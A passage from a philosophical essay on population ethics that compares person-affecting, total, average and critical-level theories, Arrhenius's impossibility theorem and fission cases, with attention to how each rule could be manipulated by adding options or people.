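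Meacham combines this with an unusual way of matching people across outcomes. People who already exist are matched with themselves. Everyone in a smaller population must also have a match in a larger one, and new people are matched to minimize harm. Suppose a 14-year-old could have a child with welfare 5 now or a different child with welfare 10 later. Meacham treats the two children as counterparts, so having a child now does 5 units of harm. The matching also deals with Broome's switched newcomer, since options a and a′ both do 3 units of harm, c does 2 and b does 1, so the verdict is b whichever child would have had welfare 1.

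Meacham applies the rule to a version of the mere addition paradox. The numbers show the harm each option does:

| Options available | 10 people at 10 | 10 at 10 and 10 at 5 | 20 people at 9 | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 0 | – | both |
| Second and third | – | 40 | 10 | third |
| First and third | 0 | – | 10 | first |
| All three | 0 | 40 | 10 | first |

The second option is as permissible as the first until the third becomes available. Meacham considers this a strength. The three pairwise verdicts are intuitive, and a theory that accepts them all can always leave something permissible only if it lets a third option affect the verdict on two others. This is a good argument that people who share those intuitions must accept *some* dependence on other options. It doesn't show that every kind of dependence is harmless. In Ross's case, minimising harm made it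 obligatory to leave Anne at 1.

The rule can also count against creating people even if nothing bad would ever happen to them, a point St Jules credits to Michelle Hutchinson. Suppose there are three possible futures. In the first, three people have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3. In the second, the same three people have 2 each. In the third, nobody exists. In each populated future, someone has one unit less than they could have had. The empty future harms nobody, so the rule requires it. If only one of the populated futures were available, the rule would permit it. Someone who wanted humanity to end could therefore make that outcome required by adding a second populated future to the options.

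Uncertainty makes this worse. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, imagines creating Eve, who will have a welfare of 100 unless a tossed coin lands on its edge, in which case she will have −1. Creating her has a tiny expected harm and not creating her has none, so minimising expected harm forbids creating her. The same reasoning applies to almost any child, who might have a bad life. Thomas suggests asking instead whether the new people's lives would be good in expectation.

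### Horton's reasonable objections

In Ross's case, Bob has 10 and complains that he could have had 1,000. Minimising harm responds to his complaint by never creating him, which is hardly what he wanted. Joe Horton calls this a backfiring objection, and has a theory that sets such objections aside. A person can reasonably object to an act if and only if they exist, have not consented to it, and had an alternative available that meets four conditions:

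1. The alternative would have been better for that person.
2. It would have given a higher total to the people who now exist.
3. The total it would have given to the people who would then have existed is higher than the total the act gives to the people who now exist.
4. Nobody could have reasonably objected to the alternative.

People should act so that nobody can reasonably object. (Horton qualifies the last condition to deal with objections that depend on one another in a circle, which does not arise in the cases below.)

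The third condition clarifies Horton's original wording. Thornley shows in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that, on the most natural reading of that wording, it would be permissible to create any number of people at −500 for no benefit. That reading considered only the people who would have existed under the alternative. If the alternative was to create nobody, those people would be no better off under it, so the miserable people could not object. Horton told Thornley that the condition should compare the two whole populations, as it does here.

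This theory handles Ross's case well. Bob cannot object to having 10, because giving him 1,000 would leave Anne at −2,000 and lower the total. Anne can object to having 1, so the theory requires giving each of them 10. The theory also gives attractive answers in Broome's family case. The second child could object to having 1, but nobody could object to b or c, so the parents may have one child or have two and share equally.

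Thornley's main objection uses the following choice:

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Can anyone reasonably object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ω | no |
| 2 | 49 | 49 | Bobby can |
| 3 | Ω | 100 | no |

If someone chooses option 2, Bobby can object that option 3 would have given him 100 and had a higher total (100 rather than 98). If someone chooses option 1, Amy would have preferred option 2, but she can't object because Bobby could have objected to option 2. So it is permissible to create Amy at 1 but wrong to create both people at 49. Thornley calls this *improvable-life avoidance*, since the theory rules out a good life because it could have been better.

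If only the first two options had been available, Amy could have objected to option 1, and option 2 would have been required. Adding option 3 therefore makes it permissible to leave Amy at 1, even if nobody intends to create Bobby alone. The numbers can be as extreme as we like. If option 2 gave both people a million and option 3 gave Bobby 2,000,001 alone, option 1 would still be permissible.

Horton had already defended a milder version, in which both people have 1 in option 2. The intuition that option 2 must be permissible seems to depend on the principle that if an act is permissible, so is any alternative that is better for some people and worse for no one. Horton rejects this principle because of a case where someone can create nobody, Amy at 1, or Amy at 100. Creating nobody is permissible, but creating Amy at 1 is wrong, even though it is worse for no one than creating nobody. Thornley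 objected that the principle applies here only if existing is better for Amy than not existing, and Horton then offered a version of the case that does not need this assumption. Thornley's remaining reply is that even if the principle is false, the intuition about 49 and 49 can be accepted without it.

Thornley also suggests a stronger reply for Horton. If someone can create nobody, Amy at 99, or Amy at 100, it may seem slightly wrong to create her at 99, even though her life would be wonderful. But in that case the missing unit is wasted. In option 2 above, Bobby has less than he could have so that Amy can have a good life too, which seems a perfectly good reason.

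### Podgorski's unanswered complaints

Abelard Podgorski's theory treats a choice as a tournament in which options compete two at a time. A person who exists in both options has a complaint against the one in which they are worse off, and the complaint is as strong as the difference in their welfare. A person who exists in only one of the two has a complaint against that option if their welfare is below zero, and the complaint is as strong as their welfare is far below zero. If their life is good, they instead *answer* complaints against that option, with a strength equal to their welfare. Such answers are meant partly to allow people to go on having children. As Campbell and Kaczmarek note, continuing the human race seems permissible even though some future people will have bad lives.

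An option's unanswered complaint is the strength of the complaints against it minus the strength of the answers, with a minimum of zero. One option *defeats* another if it faces less unanswered complaint when the two are compared. It *covers* another if it defeats both that option and everything that option defeats. An option is permissible if and only if no other option covers it. Even when options defeat each other in a circle, this rule leaves at least one permissible.

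Thornley's second case shows how this goes wrong:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Ω |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Ω | 1 |

Suppose first that only options 1 and 2 are available. Amy has a complaint of 100 against option 2, and Bobby answers only 2 units of it. Option 1 therefore defeats option 2 by 98 and covers it, so option 2 is wrong.

Adding option 3 makes option 2 permissible. Option 2 defeats option 3 by one unit, because Bobby would have 2 in option 2 and only 1 in option 3. Options 1 and 3 do not defeat each other, because nobody exists in both and nobody has a life below zero. Option 1 still defeats option 2, but it no longer covers option 2, because it no longer defeats everything that option 2 defeats.

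Thornley calls this *impairable-life acceptance*, because option 2 is permissible on the grounds that Bobby's life could have been made worse. The harm to Amy can be severe. Thornley suggests imagining that her life in option 2 is the same as in option 1, except for enough torture at the end to bring it down to 0. An official who wanted to torture Amy could make it permissible just by adding the option of creating Bobby alone at 1. No one needs to take that option, and the extra welfare Bobby gets from option 2 can be as small as we like. Podgorski considered a case with this structure and acknowledged that such cases are tricky.

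Podgorski's theory does better than Horton's in the first case. Creating Bobby alone at 100 defeats creating both at 49, but only by 2 units, because Amy's 49 offsets most of Bobby's complaint of 51. Creating both defeats creating Amy alone at 1, and creating Amy alone and creating Bobby alone do not defeat each other. Creating both is therefore permissible.

Both of Thornley's cases have the same structure. One option defeats a second, the second defeats a third, and the first and third do not defeat each other. Most people want the middle option to be permissible in the first case and forbidden in the second. A rule based only on which options defeat which cannot give both answers. A rule that gives both would also have to depend on the size of the defeats, since the middle option loses by 2 units in the first case and by 98 in the second.

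### Counting the margins

Thomas does use margins. Thomas argues that any acceptable theory should satisfy the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which says that if an option would be required over each of the others in pairwise comparisons, it should be required when all of them are available. The criterion rules out minimising total harm, because giving Anne and Bob 10 each wins both of its comparisons in Ross's case.

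For circles, Thomas adapts another idea from voting, Schulze's beatpath method. With three options in a circle, it ignores the narrowest victory and follows the other two. St Jules shows that in a case like Huemer's it can favour the large, poor population. Suppose that the original million have 100 in A, the newcomers have 1 in A+, and everyone has 4 in Z. Each comparison counts only the people who exist in both outcomes, and the margins are in millions:

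| Original people's welfare in A+ | A+ beats A by | Z beats A+ by | A beats Z by | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 200 | 96 | A |
| 201 | 101 | 100 | 96 | Z |

In the first row, the original people stay at 100. In the second, they fall to 4, although A and Z have not changed. The only difference is that A+, which nobody chooses, has become *more* attractive to them. Someone who wanted to bring about Z could therefore do so by improving A+ for the original people.

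A later theory of Thomas's, which St Jules also describes, ranks one outcome above another only if it has a higher total and does less harm when the two are compared. An option is permissible if nothing ranks above it. A+ ranks above A, and Z ranks above A+, but neither A nor Z ranks above the other, so only Z is permissible. More generally, the option with the highest total is always permissible, however badly it treats existing people, because no option can rank above it. Thomas's working paper also considers "hard" versions of the asymmetry, on which creating good lives can never justify harming people who exist independently of the choice.

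### Can any theory of this kind succeed?

Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, argues that the problem is not confined to particular rules. The argument covers every theory on which an option is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than they could have been and gives nobody a bad life they could have been spared by never existing. The central case has three options:

| Option | Ella | Many other people |
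|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | Ω |
| 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 each |

With only one other person, Fred, Horton's theory permits option 1, which leaves Ella with a miserable life when she and Fred could both have had good ones. Nobody can object to option 3, because its total is so high. Fred can therefore object to option 2, and this prevents Ella from objecting to option 1. Without option 3, Ella could object to option 1, and option 2 would be required.

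The general argument begins with only options 1 and 3. Option 3 is not required, because option 1 harms nobody: Ella gets −9 instead of −10. Adding option 2 gives Ella a complaint against option 1, but it would be strange if that created a duty to choose option 3, which is even worse for her. So if at least one option is always permissible, option 1 or option 2 must be permissible here. Option 1 seems unacceptable because it contains only a bad life when everyone could have had a good one. But with enough other people, option 2 may seem unacceptable too, because each of those people has 999 units less than they could have had.

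A defender of these theories has to reject one of these steps. They could claim that the other people's happiness neutralises the reason not to harm Ella, which would make option 3 required. Campbell answers with a case in which Georgia could have 100 alone, 101 if Hank also exists at −1,000, or 100 if Irving also exists at 1,000. Georgia has one unit less in the first and third options than in the second. If Irving's happiness neutralises that loss, the third option is required over the first, although the only difference between them is an extra happy person. The availability of the atrocious option with Hank would then create a duty to have Irving, which contradicts the procreation asymmetry.

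It seems easier to accept that option 2 is permissible however many other people there are. Campbell considers defending this by giving people who will exist anyway absolute priority over people who would have good lives only because of the choice. But suppose Josie could have a welfare of 100 alone, 101 alongside newcomers at 1, or 99 alongside the same newcomers at 99. Absolute priority requires leaving the newcomers at 1 to spare Josie a loss of two units, just as a rigid list naming only her would.

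A narrower priority, which puts lifting someone out of a bad life ahead of making good lives better, would avoid that result. It would protect Ella but give Josie no special claim, since none of her options leaves anyone with a bad life. Even this is demanding, because it would mean giving a billion new people 1 each instead of 1,000 in order to raise one person from −1 to 1.

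## Counting the welfare of everyone who could exist

Every theory so far has treated people differently depending on whether they already exist, will exist regardless of the choice, or will exist only because of it. Impersonal views ignore these differences. The best known is total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives in an outcome and ranks outcomes by the sum. It counts a possible child's welfare only in outcomes where the child exists.

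Counting the welfare of everyone who could exist removes the question of when newcomers start to count. For the parent deciding how much effort to make, total welfare is 5 without a child, 9 with a child and little effort, and 12 with a child and much effort. These totals are the same before and after the birth, so a parent who has the child in order to reach 12 has no reason to change course later. The clinic with one course of medicine likewise has no reason to restrict its later choices in advance.

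Total utilitarianism also can't lead by a series of improvements to an outcome it ranks below the starting point, because if every step raises the total, the last outcome has a higher total than the first. Adding a third option doesn't change how it ranks the other two. In Ross's case the totals are 1, 20 and −1,000, so leaving Anne at 1 is wrong whether or not the atrocious option is available.

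*Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) explains why a ranking should not shift with the date. Broome criticizes discounting future welfare relative to one's current point in time. Someone who does this may choose the act with the best consequences today while knowing that, from tomorrow's standpoint, they ought to undo it. Broome finds this very implausible, and the presentist clinic that promises its medicine to existing patients is in much the same position.

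Counting the welfare of everyone who could exist means giving up neutrality about making happy people. Total utilitarianism requires the parent to have the child, although the parent's welfare would be 5 without a child and only 4 with one.

### The case for counting possible people

Some people don't see this as a drawback. In *It's Good To Create Happy People*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that because love, friendship and joy are good, it is good to create a life full of them. Narveson had argued that creating people cannot make them better off, since they would not otherwise have existed. But the same reasoning would imply that reviving a dead person does them no good. One could answer that the dead person did once exist, and perhaps that past people are in some sense still real. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the value of reviving someone should depend on the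 metaphysics of time.

Another argument uses three buttons:

| Button | Joe, who already exists | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no change | created at 100 |
| 2 | gains 0.5 | Ω |
| 3 | gains 1 | created at 10 |

If creating Bob is neutral, button 2 is better than button 1 because it helps Joe, and button 3 is better than button 2 because it helps Joe more. But button 1 seems much better than button 3, since Bob would have 100 instead of 10 and Joe would have only one unit less. Total utilitarianism avoids this cycle by ranking button 1 first, button 3 second and button 2 last.

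Neutrality also makes the moral assessment of an act depend on how it is divided into steps. Creating a person with a welfare of 10 and then raising it by 1,000 has the same result as creating them at 1,010, but only the first option includes a benefit to someone who already exists. A person who wanted credit for doing good could therefore create people who are badly off and then improve their lives.

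Defenders of neutrality can say, as Rabinowicz does, that a world with an extra happy person is incommensurate with the world without them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that when two options are incommensurate, a large enough improvement to one normally makes it better than the other. You may be unable to rank a career in law against one in medicine, but if the legal career became enormously better, you would prefer it. Neutrality seems to imply that creating Tim with a welfare level of a trillion is still no better than creating nobody. This is a good objection to unlimited neutrality, but not to views that are neutral only about lives up to a certain welfare level and count creating better lives as an improvement.

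All these arguments concern which outcomes are better, and Broome points out that knowing which outcome is better may not settle what people must do. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still have no responsibility to do so. Accepting this would preserve much of the ordinary intuition, but it would mean giving up the simple rule that people should bring about the outcome with the highest total welfare.

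### Monsters and crowds

The ranking never changes, so nobody can manipulate it by changing who counts. But people can still change which outcomes are available, for example by creating someone who gains a lot from resources.

If each sack of grain in the valley gives one unit of welfare to whoever eats it, the four farmers have a total of 120 without Ada's children. With eight children, twelve people have 10 sacks each, and the total is still 120. Under total utilitarianism, the two outcomes are equally good, although Ada's three neighbours have lost two thirds of their grain in the second. If the children enjoyed their food slightly more than the adults, the theory would require Ada to have them.

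In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme case, the *utility monster*, a being that gets far more welfare from resources than anyone else does. If a monster in the valley gets 1,000 units from each sack, the total is highest when it eats all 120 and the farmers starve. Giving extra weight to the worse off helps the farmers only a little. If we add up the square roots of welfare levels, so that a unit counts for more when it goes to someone who has little, the best division still gives each farmer only about an eighth of a sack. A large number of small beneficiaries, such as mass-produced digital minds, could have the same effect as one monster.

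Anyone who can create a monster can therefore redirect everyone's grain. This is a way to gain by adding claimants, but a total utilitarian cannot object, because creating the monster was right in the first place. The farmers have a complaint only if the total utilitarian ranking of outcomes is itself flawed.

The repugnant conclusion raises the same problem with numbers of people instead of appetite. Parfit's version says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit suggested imagining those lives as containing nothing but muzak and potatoes. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 1.1 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1.1 trillion.

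Huemer and several others accept this conclusion. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) describes a harder one to accept, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also includes people who suffer terribly. One billion people at −100 and 1.2 trillion at 1 have a total welfare of 1.1 trillion, which again exceeds the 1 trillion total for ten billion people at 100. Someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness. Under total utilitarianism, however, any amount of suffering is acceptable if it comes with enough lives that are barely worth living.

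### Replacing people

Total utilitarianism also seems to allow killing someone and creating a happier person in their place. Singer calls beings *replaceable* if it can be permissible to kill one painlessly provided that another comes into existence whose life will contain at least as much good. Singer accepts that beings unaware of themselves as having a future, including newborn infants, are replaceable, but denies that persons are.

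The denial is hard to defend on impersonal grounds. Suppose someone has 40 units of welfare still to come, and killing them would make room for a new person whose whole life would be worth 50. If nobody else is affected, the replacement raises total welfare by 10.

McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, examines Singer's attempts to avoid this. Singer first argued that killing persons frustrates their desire to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why the satisfied desires of a new person could not make up for this. Singer answered with the debit view of preferences, on which satisfying a new desire merely cancels a debt. To explain why having children is still permissible, Singer added that lives also contain goods such as pleasure and love, whose value does not depend on anyone's desires.

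McMahan argues that this addition brings replaceability back. If those goods can outweigh all the desires that a new child will fail to satisfy, enough of them can also outweigh one person's desire to go on living. If those goods can never outweigh a frustrated desire, having children is wrong. McMahan concludes that the problem comes from the impersonal form of the theory and has little to do with whether welfare is pleasure or satisfied preferences.

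McMahan also rejects Singer's appeal to non-identity cases, in which the same number of people exist whatever happens. We may agree that creating a person who will live to 80 instead of a different person who will live to 60 matters as much as giving an existing 60-year-old another 20 years. It doesn't follow that creating someone who will live to 60 matters as much as saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, although each adds 60 years of life.

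In McMahan's own view, the interests of existing individuals matter more than the good of creating new ones. The strength of an interest depends partly on how closely a being's present mind is connected to its future one, so an infant has a weaker interest in surviving than an adult. But enough happy replacements could outweigh even an adult's interest. McMahan therefore adds a constraint against killing, which extreme circumstances could override in principle but probably never would in practice.

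This constraint protects people from being killed, but it would still allow an existing population to dwindle if the people in charge may give food, land and medicine to whoever gets the most welfare from them.

St Jules's case of humanity and the artificial minds shows how much may be at stake. Adding up the welfare levels gives these figures:

| World | Living humans (8 billion) | Future humans (1 trillion) | Artificial minds | Total | Average |
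|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | Ω | about 1 quadrillion | 1,000 |
| A+ | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 trillion at 1 | about 2 quadrillion | about 184 |
| B | 10, killed early | Ω | 11 trillion at 10,000 | about 110 quadrillion | about 9,993 |

*Repugnance and replacement* finds that many theories select B, including several with person-affecting elements:

| Theory | World it selects |
|---|---|
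| Presentism and narrow necessitarianism | A+ |
| Dasgupta's theory, narrow and wide-ish versions | A |
| Dasgupta's theory, fully wide version | B |
| Total and average utilitarianism | B |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, unless the level is extremely high | B |
| Weak actualism | B |
| Meacham's harm minimisation | B |
| Thomas's two theories | B |

St Jules does not treat this as a decisive objection to the theories that choose B. Most people think we should make some sacrifices so that future generations can live better, even if our sacrifices change who those generations are. It is not obvious why it should matter whether those generations are human. But the 8 billion living people lose nearly everything in B, and St Jules suggests that a theory with more concern for the worse off might choose A. The theories that had trouble with non-identity cases protect living people most reliably.

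### Raising the average

Average utilitarianism divides total welfare by the number of people who ever live. It prefers Huemer's small, happy population to the large, poor one, which makes it look like a better protector of existing people. But an official can raise the average without helping any of them:

| What the official does | Original 100 people | 50 new people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
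| Nothing | 4 | Ω | 4 |
| Helps everyone by one unit | 5 | Ω | 5 |
| Creates 50 people at 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Creates 50 people at 10 and takes a unit from everyone else | 3 | 10 | about 5.3 |

Under averaging, harming all 100 people while adding happy strangers ranks above helping all 100. Total utilitarianism gives the same ranking, so switching to averages does not help the official's constituents in this case.

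The average view also implies that creating people with lives not worth living can be an improvement. *How Important Is Population Ethics?* describes a case in which we learn that most people in the past were far more miserable than we thought, so that average welfare over all of history is well below zero. Adding people who were slightly less miserable than average would then be an improvement. If 1,000 people have lives at −50, adding another 1,000 at −40 raises the average to −45.

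When the average is high, the view can favour adding a few miserable people over adding many moderately happy ones. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, call this the Sadistic Conclusion. If 100 people each have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −20 lowers the average to 9.7, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to 5.5.

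The average view can also favour large numbers of mediocre lives. Suppose 2,000 people already exist at welfare level 0. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about 0.5, but adding 10,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.8.

In each of these cases, the value of adding someone depends on people the choice does not affect. Christian Tarsney's *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* describes an odd consequence of this for ordinary choices. Ava, an average utilitarian, thinks there is a one in a billion chance that solipsism is true and she is the only being who exists. She believes that if it is false, 10<sup>18</sup> beings with welfare exist over all of time. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 others 1,000 units each.

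If other people are real, helping them adds a million units, but dividing by 10<sup>18</sup> means the average rises by only 10<sup>−12</sup>. If Ava is alone, taking the unit raises the average by one. The chance that she is alone is one in a billion, so the expected gain from taking the unit is 10<sup>−9</sup>, a thousand times the expected gain from helping. To maximize the expected average, Ava should therefore be selfish, although she is almost certain that helping would do a million times more good.

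An average utilitarian could ignore such tiny probabilities, but Tarsney notes that this policy has serious drawbacks. It also wouldn't help when the probabilities are larger. Suppose an average utilitarian is 99 per cent sure that 10<sup>50</sup> beings will exist and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that only 10<sup>20</sup> will. A given benefit changes the average so much more in the smaller population that they should plan almost entirely for the unlikely case.

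### Critical levels and critical ranges

Another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to require new lives to reach a certain standard before they count as an improvement. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed number *c*, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up:

```
value of an outcome = (w1 − c) + (w2 − c) + ... + (wn − c)
```

Here w1 to wn are the welfare levels of the people in the outcome. If *c* is zero, this is total utilitarianism. If *c* is 4, a life at welfare level 1 is good for the person who lives it, but adding it lowers the value of the outcome by 3, so no number of such lives can outweigh a population of wonderful ones.

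This view implies a form of the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding 100 people at welfare level 1 lowers the value by 300, while adding two people at −100 lowers it by only 208. Someone who wanted to create two people in agony could therefore make that the better option by ensuring that the only alternative was to create 100 people with lives worth living.

A manipulator can also aim for lives just above the critical level. If that level is 4, a thousand people at 100 contribute 96,000, while a million people at 4.1 contribute 100,000. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, points out that tiny differences in welfare can then matter a great deal. If a hangnail lowers a long, eventful life from just above the level to just below it, a single life without the hangnail is better than any number of lives with it.

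No single level seems obviously right, and many people are neutral about creating lives over a wide range of levels. Critical-range utilitarianism therefore uses a set of levels and requires all of them to agree:

```
X is at least as good as Y if and only if, for every q in the range,
    sum of (welfare − q) for everyone in X
        is at least
    sum of (welfare − q) for everyone in Y
```

If X is better at some levels in the range and Y is better at others, neither outcome is at least as good as the other. In one of Thornley's examples, one person has a welfare of 5 in X, and three people have 2 each in Y. When the level *q* is 0, X has a value of 5 and Y has a value of 6, so Y is better. When *q* is 4, X has a value of 1 and Y has a value of −6, so X is better. A range that includes both levels therefore leaves X and Y unranked.

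Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, distinguish this formula, which they call critical-band utilitarianism, from one under which X is better only if it does strictly better at every level. The two can differ at the ends of the range. If the range runs from 0 to 10 inclusive, adding someone whose welfare is exactly 10 is an improvement under the formula above but leaves the outcomes unranked under the stricter one.

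With a range from 0 to 10, Broome's objection that neutrality is "greedy" looks like this:

| Change | Effect on value at q = 0 | Effect on value at q = 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a person at 6 | +6 | −4 | unranked |
| Lower someone's welfare by 5 | −5 | −5 | worse |
| Lower someone's welfare by 5 and add a person at 6 | +1 | −9 | unranked |
| Lower someone's welfare by 500 and add 100 people at 6 | +100 | −900 | unranked |
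| Raise someone's welfare by 3 and add a person at 6 | +9 | −1 | unranked |

Like Cain's existence in the earlier case, adding the person at 6 cancels the verdict that harming someone by 5 makes things worse. Adding enough people can cancel a harm of any size. It can also cancel a benefit, as the last row shows.

Broome applies this to global warming, which will kill huge numbers of people and also change how many people are ever born. If changes in population are neutral in this greedy way, they will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we could no longer say that global warming is bad, whether the population rose or fell. Broome considers this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level.

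A polluting firm could use greediness as an excuse by paying for enough births to offset the harm it causes, but only if the firm can make the harm and the births inseparable. If the firm could pay for the births without polluting, that outcome would contain the same people and be better, so the pollution would have no excuse.

Besides the problem of greediness, Shah's money pump can also work against someone who treats unranked trades as permissible. If Alice's two possible lives are at welfare levels 3 and 9, creating her and later returning to a world without her are both unranked changes, so the person can still end up 98 cents poorer. They can avoid this by refusing any trade that would leave things worse than an outcome they gave up earlier, but then whether a trade is permissible depends on past choices as well as on the outcomes.

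Some philosophers accept greediness, but Thornley argues that they must accept a great deal of it. With a range from 0 to 10, a population of a hundred people at welfare level 100 and 2,223 people at level 1 is not better than a population of a hundred people at level −100, even though everyone in the first has a good life and everyone in the second has a terrible one.

Gustafsson (2020), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, tries to soften such results by classing lives within the range as "undistinguished", a category separate from good, bad and neutral. A large population of undistinguished lives would then be hard to rank against terrible ones, but no population of good lives would be. The arithmetic stays the same, however, and a manipulator can still cancel a harm by adding people.

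### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Each of these views has at least one conclusion that is hard to accept, and this may be unavoidable. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. The 2011 theorem by Arrhenius uses five:

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population. |
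| General non-extreme priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living makes up for a slight loss to one other person. |
| Non-elitism | Lowering one person at the top slightly is at least as good as leaving them there, if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same new level. |
| Weak non-sadism | There is some number of lives at some bad level such that adding people with good lives instead, however many, is at least as good. |
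| Weak quality addition | Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living. |

Total utilitarianism violates the last condition, because enough lives at 1 can outweigh any number of terrible ones. Average utilitarianism and critical-level views with a level above zero violate weak non-sadism. The range from 0 to 10 also violates it, because adding enough people at 1 is not at least as good as adding a few miserable people.

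The proof links many small trades. Non-elitism and general non-extreme priority each allow a slight loss to one person in return for gains to many others. Repeating these trades can bring people down from excellent lives to terrible ones, and anyone who accepts every trade must accept the result. Huemer's argument is similar, but Arrhenius's conditions are weaker and harder to reject than the claim that benign additions are improvements.

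Simon Knutsson objects that the conditions in most of Arrhenius's theorems assume that making happy people happier can compensate for making someone else's suffering worse. He thinks a satisfactory theory should not allow such trades, in which case those theorems pose no difficulty for it.

The theorem also assumes that a finite number of slight steps can lead from an excellent life to a terrible one. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* illustrates a reason to doubt this with Roger Crisp's story of a soul who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster with mild, constant pleasure. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think no number of days could make it as good as Haydn's.

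A view called Lexical Totalism turns this into a ranking. It counts higher goods such as love and autonomy separately from lower goods such as simple pleasure, and uses the lower goods only to break ties. It satisfies all five conditions, and it implies that no number of contented oysters outweighs one Haydn. But Thornley proves that the impossibility returns when we rank risky prospects instead of certain outcomes. The revised conditions allow a slightly higher *risk* of a large loss to one person in return for enough gains to others. These conditions remain plausible even if no series of slight steps connects the oyster's life to Haydn's, and almost everything we do carries some risk.

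Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that policymakers may not need to worry about the theorems, because the populations they can affect are finite. The limit could be as high as 10<sup>80</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. Some rankings satisfy versions of the conditions restricted to populations below the limit, and leave the ranking of larger populations undecided. Such a ranking may be enough for many policies, but it gives little protection against manipulation, because it can agree with total utilitarianism on every population below the limit. Huemer's 100 million poor people and St Jules's 11 trillion artificial minds are both far below the limit.

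The theorem matters mainly to people who hope to escape exploitation by adopting a fixed ranking of outcomes and keeping to it. They can avoid reversing their own decisions, but if they accept the theorem's assumptions, their ranking must sometimes favour an outcome that seems clearly worse than another, or at least fail to rank it lower. Someone with enough control over which people come into existence may be able to make them face that choice. The theorem does not prove that every rule about who counts is exploitable. None of its conditions concerns manipulation, and total utilitarianism breaks one of them without being open to loss by steps. Nor does the theorem directly cover presentism or other rules whose verdicts change with the date or the available options, since these do not provide a single ranking of outcomes.

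## Copies, divided persons and votes

To add up welfare, share out grain or count votes, we have to know how many individuals there are. This is usually easy with human beings, but philosophers have described cases where it isn't. Suppose that Ada, instead of having children, could divide into three adults, each with her memories, character and plans. If all three count, six people share the valley's 120 sacks and the three Adas get 60 between them, the same as Ada's household got when she had two children.

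A rigid list naming the original four farmers doesn't settle how to divide the grain. If each of the three Adas inherits her full place, her claim triples without a name being added to the list. If none of them does, Ada loses her grain through an operation that preserved everything she cared about in surviving. If they share her place, they get 10 sacks each while their neighbours get 30.

### When one person becomes two

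Thornley uses division, or *fission*, to argue against person-affecting views in general. Surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her psychology, and her stream of consciousness would continue unbroken into both of theirs. In the table, Anna's number for the split covers only her life before the operation.

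| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Ω | Ω |
| Split | 70 | 100 | 100 |

Person-affecting views must say whether Lefty and Righty are *extra* people. If both are, we compare only Anna's 80 with her 70, and many of these views forbid the operation. Yet the operation seems good for Anna. If only the left half of her brain survived, she would have 70 and then another 100, in what looks like ordinary survival. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" It is hard to see how the right half surviving too could make the operation a loss for her.

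Calling only one of them extra would be arbitrary, since the two halves of the brain may be exactly alike. A compromise is to give each of them half weight. Thornley tests this with two other ways of splitting Anna:

| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty | Total at half weight | Total at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | Ω | Ω | 80 | 80 |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
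| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 130 |

Half weight ranks not splitting first. But the unequal split seems better for Anna than not splitting, because with Lefty alone she would have 10 and then 90, and Righty's existence doesn't reduce that. The equal split seems better still, because Righty gains more than Lefty loses. If so, half weight favours an option that is worse for Anna, even though she is the only person who exists whichever option is chosen.

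One could reply that Anna has a fixed amount of self-concern, which her successors share, so Lefty matters half as much to her once Righty exists. Thornley answers with a case in which Lefty would have a welfare of −100 alone, but −180 if Righty also existed, and Righty would have −10. If Anna's concern is split equally, the second outcome is better because the average rises from −100 to −95, even though Lefty suffers much more and Righty suffers too.

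The philosopher David Lewis suggested that two people share the body all along and separate at fission. On his view, Righty does not exist if the operation never happens. Someone could revise the view to count both people even without the operation. But suppose Anna would have a welfare of −100 without the split, and each branch would have −99 with it. On the revised view, the split is better for both people, although it nearly doubles the total suffering.

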